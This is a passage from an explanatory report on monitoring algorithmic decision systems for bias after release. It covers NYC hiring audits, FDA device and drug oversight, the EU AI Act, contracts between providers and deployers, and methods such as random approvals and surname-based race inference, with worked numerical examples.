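An agency that releases a system partly to learn whether it is biased exposes people to an uncertain risk, as a medical researcher does when trying an unproven treatment. The researcher normally needs the patients' consent and the approval of an independent committee, and patients may leave the study. Benefit claimants usually can't refuse to take part, and the people who bear the risk may gain little from what the agency learns.

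One reply is that the old process also imposes risks that nobody consented to. In the foster-care trial, for example, there was a large racial gap in investigations under the old process, so keeping it would also have harmed people. This is a good reply when the organisation has measured the old process, but many have not.

Every release has uncertain effects, and monitoring adds only a record of them, as defenders of monitored release also point out. This is a strong argument against releasing a system without monitoring, but it doesn't justify releasing one early when an affordable test could have found the bias.

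The objection therefore rules out using the public as a substitute for tests that are feasible before release. If uncertainty remains after those tests, an organisation can adopt some of the protections of medical research. It can tell people that it is using the system, let them ask for a human decision, give someone outside the project the power to stop it, and compensate those it harms. These protections do not amount to consent, but they reduce what unwilling participants could lose.

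### New York City's yearly bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They therefore need an audit before they first use the tool and a new one each year they keep using it. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the four-fifths ratio, which the law calls the impact ratio, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

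The law sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that it also does not require any action when an audit finds a disparity. Monitoring needs a rule for acting on results, and the law requires repeated measurement without one. The city's rules also leave much to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, or how the auditor should gain access to the algorithm.

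Few employers have published audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for about 18 months and found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry survey found that more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated scoring.

Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or is exempt from it, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgements. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this uncertainty about compliance.

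The published audits are also weak evidence. Three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, but the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Another 16% used test data, and in some cases the applicant scores came from a random number generator. An audit of random scores would usually find similar results for every group, however biased the tool is.

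Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. But 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants, and this can change the result completely. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to group B, and 50% of the most successful group, so the reported ratio is 0.8. The auditor does not know the group of another 100 applicants. If all of them belonged to group B, its selection rate could be anywhere between

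40 / 200 = 20% and 140 / 200 = 70%

and the ratio anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

The yearly limit had little effect. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found successors in 2024 for only 13, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period. Some employers posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier results. Comparing one year with the next, the main reason to repeat an audit, was often impossible.

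The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner told the City Council that the department had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed.

An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests why complaints were rare. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies and called the enforcement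 system "ineffective".

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. DCWP refused to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law.

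Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes no change to the rules on hiring tools, and New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (Local Law 25 of 2026) orders only a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but an employer could still publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

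### US medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market and can act against one already on sale. Most AI devices reach the market through clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

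The public evidence at clearance is often thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's published summaries for every AI device cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Many summaries contained no information about patient demographics or any assessment of bias. Most of the few devices with a reported study design had been studied only on past data. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information, but a hospital choosing a device cannot see it.

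This makes monitoring after clearance more important. In the same study, 5.2% of the devices had adverse event reports and 5.8% had been recalled, lower rates than for other devices cleared by the same route. The devices may be safer, or users may be failing to recognise or report the devices' errors. If a triage tool ranks an urgent scan too low, for example, the hospital may record a late diagnosis and never connect it to the software.

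Even if the reports in the FDA's MAUDE database were complete, they would be poor evidence of bias. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted them into 27 broad kinds of device problem, one of which covers software, including AI. Suppose a device misses 10% of cases in one group of patients and 20% in another. Each report describes one missed case, so nobody can calculate either rate without knowing how many patients in each group had the disease. If the second group is small enough, it will produce fewer reports despite its higher risk.

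The FDA can also decide part of the balance between testing and monitoring in advance. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared device ordinarily needs a new clearance, which discourages frequent corrections to the model. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results each must achieve, and the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another application.

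A plan could, for example, let a manufacturer retrain a model each year on condition that the true positive rate doesn't fall for women, for men or for any large ethnic group. But a plan with conditions only on overall performance could have allowed the update to the pneumonia model described earlier, which helped men more than women. A plan also covers only foreseen changes, so a manufacturer that discovers an unexpected bias may still need a new clearance to correct it. And permission to change a device doesn't by itself require anyone to look for bias.

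### Drugs after approval

Drug regulators have long accepted that trials before approval miss some harm. If a side effect occurs in a share r of patients, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients that finds no case can therefore rule out only a risk above about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If 300 of the patients are from one group, the limit for that group is about one in 100.

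In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. After approval, 71 of them (32%) had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or an FDA safety announcement. The median time from approval to the first of these actions was 4.2 years. Only three products were withdrawn, so the usual remedy was to change the advice on how to use the drug.

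Drugs are in some ways easier to test and monitor than AI systems. A tablet's composition stays the same, whereas a provider may retrain a model several times a year. Drugs also usually go through randomised trials before release, which few decision systems do. A patient with a new symptom has a reason to see a doctor, but an applicant refused by a biased system knows only that they were refused, not how the system treated others. An organisation that waits for complaints about an AI system will therefore probably learn less than a drug regulator does.

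The sleeping pill zolpidem shows how long a difference between groups can go uncorrected. The FDA approved it in 1992 but waited until 2013 to have the recommended dose for women halved, from 10 to 5 milligrams for standard tablets. Women eliminate the drug more slowly than men. In studies of the 10-milligram dose, about 15% of women and 3% of men still had enough in their blood eight hours later to impair driving. A test before approval could have found this difference, because women are a large group and drug levels in their blood can be measured before a product goes on sale.

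## Assigning responsibility for monitoring

Few AI systems have a regulator with powers like the FDA's, so the organisation that uses a system has to decide who looks for bias, who checks that work and who can switch the system off. It should make these decisions before release, because managers who depend on a system rarely choose to stop it.

### Roles inside the organisation

Monitoring starts with an inventory, a list of every system that makes or supports decisions about people. Some systems are easy to miss, because a department may buy ordinary software that includes a scoring feature, or a supplier may add one in an update. Each entry should give the decision the system affects, the people concerned, the supplier, the current version, the date of the last review and the owner's name. An inventory also shows which systems share data. Without that information, if three models use the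 same faulty address file, the reviewers of each model might dismiss the result as a small local problem.

The owner is one named person who answers for the system's results, usually the manager of the service that uses it. At a benefits agency, this would be the head of claims rather than the data scientist who built the model, because bias can also come from caseworkers and procedures. The owner maintains the monitoring plan, which states what to measure, how often, who does it and which results trigger action. A committee makes a poor owner because each member can assume another has read the figures.

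Owners have a conflict of interest. The head of claims probably has targets for cost and speed that the system helps to meet. A reviewer who does not report to the owner should therefore recalculate the group gaps from the raw records. Choices that look technical, such as leaving out withdrawn applications or merging several small groups into "other", can hide a gap. The reviewer needs access to the records, enough statistical skill to question such choices, and a way to report to someone above the owner.

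Somebody must also have the authority to suspend the system when the owner objects. This can be a small group, such as the director of operations, a lawyer and a claimants' representative. In the earlier benefits example, the biased system wrongly refused 40 extra people a month. If the group met only every three months, it would take six weeks on average to respond to an alarm, and the system would wrongly refuse 60 more people. One member should be able to suspend the system at once and leave the full group to decide whether to restart it.

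The group also needs options between full use and a complete shutdown. It could stop automatic refusals while approvals continue, or return to the previous version. Before a restart, the reviewer should confirm in writing that the correction worked.

All this takes staff time, and a rough calculation shows where a budget usually falls short. Suppose an agency has 40 systems. Eight of them affect people seriously and need a five-day review every quarter, and the other 32 need two days a year. The scheduled work comes to

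8 × 4 × 5 + 32 × 2 = 224 days

which would fully occupy one reviewer. If a dozen unexpected changes a year each need another five-day review, the agency is 60 days short. The reviewer will probably drop the unexpected reviews, because nobody has put them in a calendar, although a sudden change is when a new bias is most likely to appear.

The monitoring schedule should depend on how fast evidence arrives. An agency that decides thousands of claims a week can check approval rates every month, but it may have to wait a year to check error rates. For a group with only five cases a quarter, quarterly checks mostly produce noise.

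### Events that call for an early review

Some changes should prompt a review before the next scheduled one, most importantly a new population, a new version of the model or a new use.

The owner should ask for a review when the system is applied to a new population, because a model that worked well before can then perform poorly, as happened with Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model. A new version also requires a review, even if the supplier calls the change minor, such as a different cut-off score. So does a new use, which can begin without any technical change, as when managers use a tool for sorting job applications to rank existing staff for redundancy. The owner should also ask for a review when the process around the system changes, for example when caseworkers receive new instructions on overruling the score.

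Owners do not always hear about these events, so an organisation should use its existing paperwork to alert them. The purchasing department could refuse to renew a contract, and the IT department could refuse to install an update, until the owner has recorded whether the change needs a review.

A gradual change in population creates no document that would prompt a review, so the plan needs a numerical threshold. For example, it could require a review whenever a group's share of applicants rises or falls by a quarter from its level at the last review, such as from 12% to 15%. The threshold is arbitrary, but it sets in advance how large a change has to be. A group with only ten applicants a month will often cross the threshold by chance, so its share should be measured over a longer period.

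### Central, local and outsourced monitoring

A large organisation can put the reviewers in one central team, leave each site to monitor itself, or pay an outside firm.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Central team | Pools cases from every site and uses the same measures | Overlooks a problem at one site, or does not understand local practice |
| Local staff | Know how colleagues use the system and can act quickly | Have too few cases, and often report to the owner |
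| Outside firm | Brings skills and some independence | Sees only what the client supplies, depends on the client for its fee, and cannot stop the system |

Suppose ten hospitals of equal size use the same screening model, and each sees 60 true cases a year from a small patient group. Detecting a five-point gap between that group's rate of missed cases and other patients' takes about 600 true cases from the group. One hospital would need ten years to find the gap, whereas a central team pooling data from all ten could find it in one.

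Pooling can also hide a bias. If one of the ten hospitals has a gap of 20 points and the others have none, the pooled gap is two points. The central team might miss this, even though a nurse at that hospital might already know that staff skip the follow-up call for patients who need an interpreter. The central team should report results for each site as well as the total, and the local owner at any site that stands out should have to explain why.

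New York's hiring audits show how outsourcing can fail. The independent auditors often had incomplete data and had no power to act when a tool had a low impact ratio. An organisation can hire outsiders to run the calculations and criticise the system, but it must keep someone in-house who is responsible for monitoring, and it must retain the authority to suspend the system.

These arguments favour dividing responsibility in most large organisations. The central team sets the measures and pools the data, local owners investigate and act, and an outside firm occasionally checks the central team. A small organisation may have no central team and depend on the provider or a shared service.

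### What bank model-risk rules offer

Banks have managed models this way for longer than most organisations. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. It called for an inventory of models, validation by people without a stake in the result, and a review of each model at least once a year.

US regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps much of its structure. It recommends an inventory, clear responsibilities, ongoing monitoring and "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who have the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. Internal audit then checks whether these arrangements work. Banks should also monitor models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code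 and data secret.

The new guidance is looser. It lets each bank decide how often to review its models and says that the quality of validation depends more on rigour than on how a bank organises its staff. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). According to KPMG (2026), the regulators planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including these. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the regulators withdrew on the same day, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

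The definition of risk is a deeper problem for bias. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and banks give most attention to models with large exposures or an important purpose. In the earlier lending example, approving creditworthy applicants at the same rate in both groups would have meant 90 more loans to group B. Assuming a profit of $1,000 a loan, the bank loses $90,000, which is trivial for a bank of that size. It could therefore rank the model as low-risk even though the model wrongly turns away half of a group's creditworthy applicants. An organisation that borrows the banks' structure should rank its systems by the harm they can do to people as well as by the money at stake.

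### What the provider and the deployer can each see

Neither the provider nor the deployer has all the evidence.

| Evidence | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, code and past test results | Yes | Only what the provider shares |
| Changes between versions | Yes | Only with notice |
| Scores given to real people | Only if the system reports back | Yes, if it keeps logs |
| Staff decisions to overrule the score | Rarely | Yes |
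| Later outcomes, such as repayment or diagnosis | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Results at other customers | Sometimes | No |

Suppose a hospital finds that a model it bought misses more cases in women than in men. The hospital can check whether its doctors ignore the model's warnings more often for women. It cannot tell whether the latest update caused the gap, or whether other hospitals have the same gap, which would suggest that the problem lies in the model. The provider could answer both questions, but it may not know that the gap exists, because it never learns which patients turned out to be ill.

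It makes sense to divide monitoring duties between the deployer and the provider according to what each can see. The deployer measures gaps between groups in real decisions and reports them. The provider compares results across customers, looks for causes in the model and warns every customer when it finds a fault. If the contract does not settle who does what, each can blame the other. For example, when a hospital deploys the model, the provider can attribute a gap to the hospital's unusual patients, and the hospital can reply that it has no access to the model.

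### What the contract must secure

The contract should give the deployer a log of each case with the inputs, the score, the model version, the cut-off and the time. The deployer can add the final decision and, later, the outcome. It has to keep these logs until the outcome is known and somebody has analysed it. If a tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, a deployer that deletes its logs after six months loses them 18 months before that period ends.

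Providers should announce changes early enough for deployers to run the old and new versions on the same past cases. Most people will get the same result from both, so the reviewer can concentrate on those whose results differ and see which groups gain or lose. Providers often prefer to update every customer at once, because old versions cost money to maintain. Giving deployers the right to delay an update by 30 days, except for urgent security repairs, would be a reasonable compromise.

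Testing access means permission to submit altered cases, such as the same job application under two names, and to show the results to a regulator or outside auditor. A licence that bans testing or requires the results to be kept confidential would prevent this.

The contract should also require the provider to help correct bias. It can set a deadline for the provider to investigate, require the provider to keep the previous version available, and let the deployer suspend the system without paying for the months it is off. A licence may forbid the deployer to recalibrate or retrain the model, as Davis and colleagues found for clinical models, so the contract should list the adjustments the deployer can make alone.

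The provider cannot compare deployers unless they send back outcomes, overrides and figures by group, and data protection law limits what they can send. Often a deployer can send counts instead of personal records. The numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each group are enough to calculate its error rates, though very small counts may still identify someone.

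A small clinic can't negotiate these terms with a large software company. It could buy through a purchasing group, or a public authority could make the terms a condition of every tender.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act legally requires part of this division for high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and uses listed in the act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of the listed uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. The table follows the amended text, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

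| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, using data from monitoring |
| 15(4) | Provider | Reduce feedback from biased outputs in systems that keep learning after release |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if it presents a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, under a written plan |

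Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to reassess the risks later in light of what monitoring finds. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If judges overrule the same score more often for one group of defendants, the provider may argue that it can't reasonably reduce that risk in either way.

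Article 15(4) addresses feedback like that in the earlier fraud example, but only in systems that "continue to learn" after release. A provider that retrains its model once a year and issues a new version could argue that its system does not continue to learn. Article 10, on training data, partly closes this gap by requiring providers to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

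Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Human oversight must be assigned to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, but the article does not require a reviewer independent of the owner.

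The deployer's monitoring duty depends heavily on the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires the instructions to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". If they explain how to check that the software is running but do not mention differences in performance between groups, a deployer could follow them and never look for bias. Other law still forbids discrimination but does not necessarily require anyone to measure it. The amended act also lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect bias, but it does not require them to look for bias.

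Under a further exemption, a financial institution that follows EU rules on its internal governance automatically meets the monitoring duty for deployers in Article 26. If those rules focus on financial losses, they have the same weakness as the US guidance.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect data "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints is not enough. It mentions data that deployers "may" provide but does not itself oblige them to supply any, so a provider that wants repayment records or diagnoses needs a contract with the deployer. The act provides for voluntary model terms, but these are for contracts between providers and their suppliers, such as the company behind an underlying model. Providers and deployers must both keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides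 otherwise.

Under Article 25, a deployer also legally becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could fall into the last category. A change counts as substantial only if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. A provider can therefore make local corrections easier by assessing foreseeable adjustments before the sale, such as recalibration on a hospital's own patients.

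### When the EU duties begin

The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Sources disagree about when Article 72 applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* records that it began to apply to providers of AI in regulated products on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the later dates for the rules on high-risk systems and does not treat Article 72 separately.

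The disagreement comes from a change in wording. The original act postponed the rule that makes AI in regulated products high-risk, together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", a phrase broad enough to include Article 72. The amendment instead postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that provisions without their own date keep the general date of 2 August 2026.

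Article 72 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but on the best reading of the text it does not yet require any provider to monitor anything. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed. The requirements that providers must check for continuing compliance are postponed too. Every system on sale today also falls under Article 111(2). Under that article, the act applies to high-risk systems placed on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

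The timetable for guidance fits this reading. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 September 2027 as the Commission's deadline for guidance on the monitoring plan, three months before the first providers would need one. A court could read the provisions differently, but providers can plan on Article 72 taking practical effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

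Under Article 111(2), if a provider first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, private lenders can keep using it outside the high-risk rules. According to the amendment's introduction, one unit sold before the cutoff date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private provider that finds a bias in an older system may have a reason to avoid a thorough redesign, because a significant change would bring the whole system under the act.

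### Rules in the United States

The nearest US federal equivalent covers only the government's own systems. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and keep an inventory of their AI uses. Larger agencies must also set up a governance board. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. For these systems, it requires testing before release, an impact assessment with an independent review, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

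Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and were to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet them. This rule is stronger than New York's because failure has a consequence. But the chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations. The same officer is responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, and so has the same conflict of interest as a system's owner, but at a higher level. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or bind private companies.

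Colorado went further than any other state in requiring monitoring by law. Its 2024 AI act, as passed, required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, assess each system yearly and after substantial changes, and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. The legislature then postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and proposals to replace it followed. The 2024 text is a useful model for yearly reviews, but it may not reflect a company's current duties in Colorado.

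California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep the related data for four years, long enough to follow many employees' later performance. They do not require employers to test for bias, but they make such testing relevant to discrimination claims. A court or agency can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. An employer that found a gap and ignored it could have a harder time defending itself.

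California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require businesses to assess the risks of some automated decisions about people. A business must review its assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The 45-day requirement is similar to a trigger for early review, but the assessment covers privacy risks in general, and businesses need not measure gaps between groups as part of it.

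### What organisations do in practice

In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey. About 65% of the hospitals used AI or other predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients' data, but only 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to check models locally if they built their own, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

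A later analysis by the federal office for health information technology suggests improvement. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI. Of these, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. The two analyses may count partial checks differently, so the rise could be smaller than it looks. The figures are also self-reported, and a hospital that compared men and women once, on one model, could report that it evaluates for bias.

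Small, rural and independent hospitals lagged in the 2024 survey. They also have too few patients in some groups to detect a gap alone. Money for a local reviewer would help them less than a provider or regional body that pooled results from many hospitals and reported each hospital's figures back to it.

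## Collecting outcomes and group data

Organisations usually store what a system decided about each person. To calculate a group's error rate, they also need to know what happened later and which group each person belongs to, but they often lack this information.

### What to log for each decision

The log has to capture most of its fields at the moment of the decision, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards.

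| Field | What nobody can work out without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as the system received them | Whether faulty data caused a gap, or whether another model would have decided differently |
| Model version | Whether an update caused the gap |
| Score | Whether the score is calibrated in each group, or whether a different threshold would narrow the gap |
| Threshold | Whether the scores changed or somebody moved the cut-off |
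| Human action, with the reason | Whether the bias comes from the model or from staff |
| Later outcome, with its date | Any error rate |

Suppose group B's approval rate falls from 31% to 24%. If the log contains scores but not thresholds, the reviewer can't tell whether a higher threshold contributed to the fall. Inputs can also be lost when a log only points to a customer's current record. If the customer has since moved, the record no longer shows the address that the model scored.

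A blank outcome can mean that the loan is too recent to judge, that the lender refused it, or that a clerk forgot to fill in the field. Software that treats every blank as "no default" can make the group with the most blanks look the safest. The log should have a separate code for each case.

Rao and colleagues report that logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent, and that even timestamps can help an outsider identify someone. It is therefore safer to keep group membership in a separate table that is linked by case number and that caseworkers cannot open. European standards on logging are still in draft.

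### Outcomes that arrive late

When outcomes take years to appear, a reviewer should compare cases of the same age. Suppose 0.5% of a lender's loans go bad each month in both group A and group B, but group B's loans are newer because its applications rose recently. If group A's loans are 20 months old and group B's are ten months old, about 10% of group A's loans have gone bad and only 5% of group B's. Comparing all the loans as they stood at ten months old removes this false gap.

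An early indicator is an event that comes soon after the decision and helps predict the final outcome. A lender that wants to know who will default within three years could look at who misses a payment in the first six months. This saves time, but the indicator may predict the outcome better in one group than in another.

For example, suppose 10% of borrowers in each group miss an early payment, and half of them later default. Among the other 90%, the default rate is 5% in group A and 12% in group B, perhaps because more people in group B have seasonal work. The rate of missed early payments is the same in both groups, but the final default rate is 9.5% in group A and 15.8% in group B. The lender can find this gap by comparing missed early payments with the final outcomes of old loans, separately for each group. It should repeat the check as new outcomes arrive, because the relationship can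 change.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Waiting doesn't help with selective labels, where the decision itself determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

One remedy is to have experts reassess a random sample of refused cases. Before they do, someone removes the score, the original decision and, as far as possible, anything that reveals the person's group. Two experts judge each file separately, and a third settles disagreements. The share of refusals they would have approved estimates how often the system refuses people wrongly.

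Small groups need more than their proportional share of the sample. If an agency refuses 9,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, a simple random sample of 500 will include about 50 from group B. If 10% of group B's refusals are wrong, the margin of error for its error rate is about eight percentage points. Drawing 250 files from each group reduces that margin to less than four points. If each expert spends an hour on a file, the first two readings of all 500 files take 1,000 hours, more than half a working year for one person.

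Expert review works well for benefit claims, where a complete file usually settles whether someone is entitled. It works poorly for loans, because an expert can only predict repayment, as the model did. Experts can also share the system's bias. If an office has always doubted one group's documents, experts who trained there may doubt them too. The agency must correct every wrongful refusal it finds and pay what it owes.

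The other remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the system would refuse. Recall the lender that approved 400 of 500 creditworthy applicants in group A and 150 of 300 in group B. Suppose it refused 500 people in group A and 750 in group B, including those who were creditworthy. If it approves one in ten of them at random, it makes 50 extra loans in group A and 75 in group B. On average, 10 and 15 of these borrowers repay. Each of them represents ten people, so the estimated true positive rates are

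group A: 400 / (400 + 10 × 10) = 80%

group B: 150 / (150 + 15 × 10) = 50%

The lender's ordinary records would have shown 100% for both groups. With so few extra loans, the estimates could vary by chance from about 72% to 90% for group A and from 41% to 65% for group B, but the gap would still be visible.

Of the 125 extra borrowers, 100 default. If each default costs the lender $5,000 and each good loan earns $1,000, the lender loses $475,000 collecting this information. It could save money by limiting the extra approvals to people who scored just below the threshold, but it would then learn nothing about those with the lowest scores, and a badly biased model may have given creditworthy members of group B very low scores.

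Borrowers who default can also end up with debts and a damaged credit record. A lender that makes such loans for its own information should keep them small and absorb the losses instead of pursuing the borrowers. Random approval is unacceptable where a wrong approval could endanger someone else, as when a court releases a dangerous defendant.

In fraud screening, an agency can do the equivalent by investigating some claims that the model did not select. In the earlier example of feedback, two groups committed fraud equally often, but the agency's records increasingly suggested that group A committed more. If the agency had used 200 of its 1,000 yearly investigations on claims drawn at random from all claims, it would have found about ten frauds in each group and seen that the rates were equal. The drawback is that about 180 honest claimants a year would face an investigation that nothing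 in their claims prompted.

A lender can sometimes avoid experimenting by checking with a credit bureau whether people it refused repaid a loan from someone else. This is cheap, but it covers only the people who found another lender, and they were probably better risks than those who did not.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking people is usually the most accurate way to collect group data. The question should be on a separate form that explains why it is being asked, lets people decline and never reaches the person making the decision. But the law may forbid asking. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, religion or sex, except on applications for home mortgages.

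Many people also decline to answer. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. Those who answer may differ from those who don't. Among White members who answered, 34.6% held senior jobs, compared with an estimated 23.3% of White members in a random sample. The two populations are not strictly comparable, but a difference of this size suggests that volunteers do not represent other members well. An organisation would learn more by asking a few thousand people chosen at random and following up with those who do not reply.

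Linking to official records avoids having to ask people. In six southern US states, for example, the voter register includes the race that each voter reported. But not everyone registers, and people who move or change their names are harder to match. Records can also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that delays in recording patients' race distorted estimates of health disparities. Inferring the missing data from names and addresses did not reliably help, and often overestimated how common a condition was in minority groups.

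A trusted third party, such as a university or statistics office, can hold the group data instead. The deployer sends case numbers and results, and the third party returns only the rates for each group. Airbnb used an outside partner to estimate the race that others would perceive a guest to be, which is a sensible measure for studying how hosts treat guests. Using a third party keeps sensitive data away from the people making decisions, but it costs money and creates another place from which the data could leak.

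### Inferring race from surname and address

When none of this is possible, US organisations often infer race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, and adjusts that share using the person's address:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of the same product over all groups

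P(area | group) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises US lenders, described its own version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). According to the census list it used, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic White. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that all other Smiths are Black, and that a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's White adults and 8 in 100,000 of its Black adults. The probability that a Smith who lives there is Black is

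0.27 × 8 / (0.27 × 8 + 0.73 × 1) = 75%

The address raises the probability from 27% to 75%. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that this is not strictly true, since Asian Americans named Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in a Koreatown.

The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it knew the applicants' race. In 95% of random pairings of a Black applicant with an applicant of another race, the method gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, it was only slightly better than guessing. The CFPB had dropped 12% of its original sample, nearly all because the applicant's surname was not on the census list.

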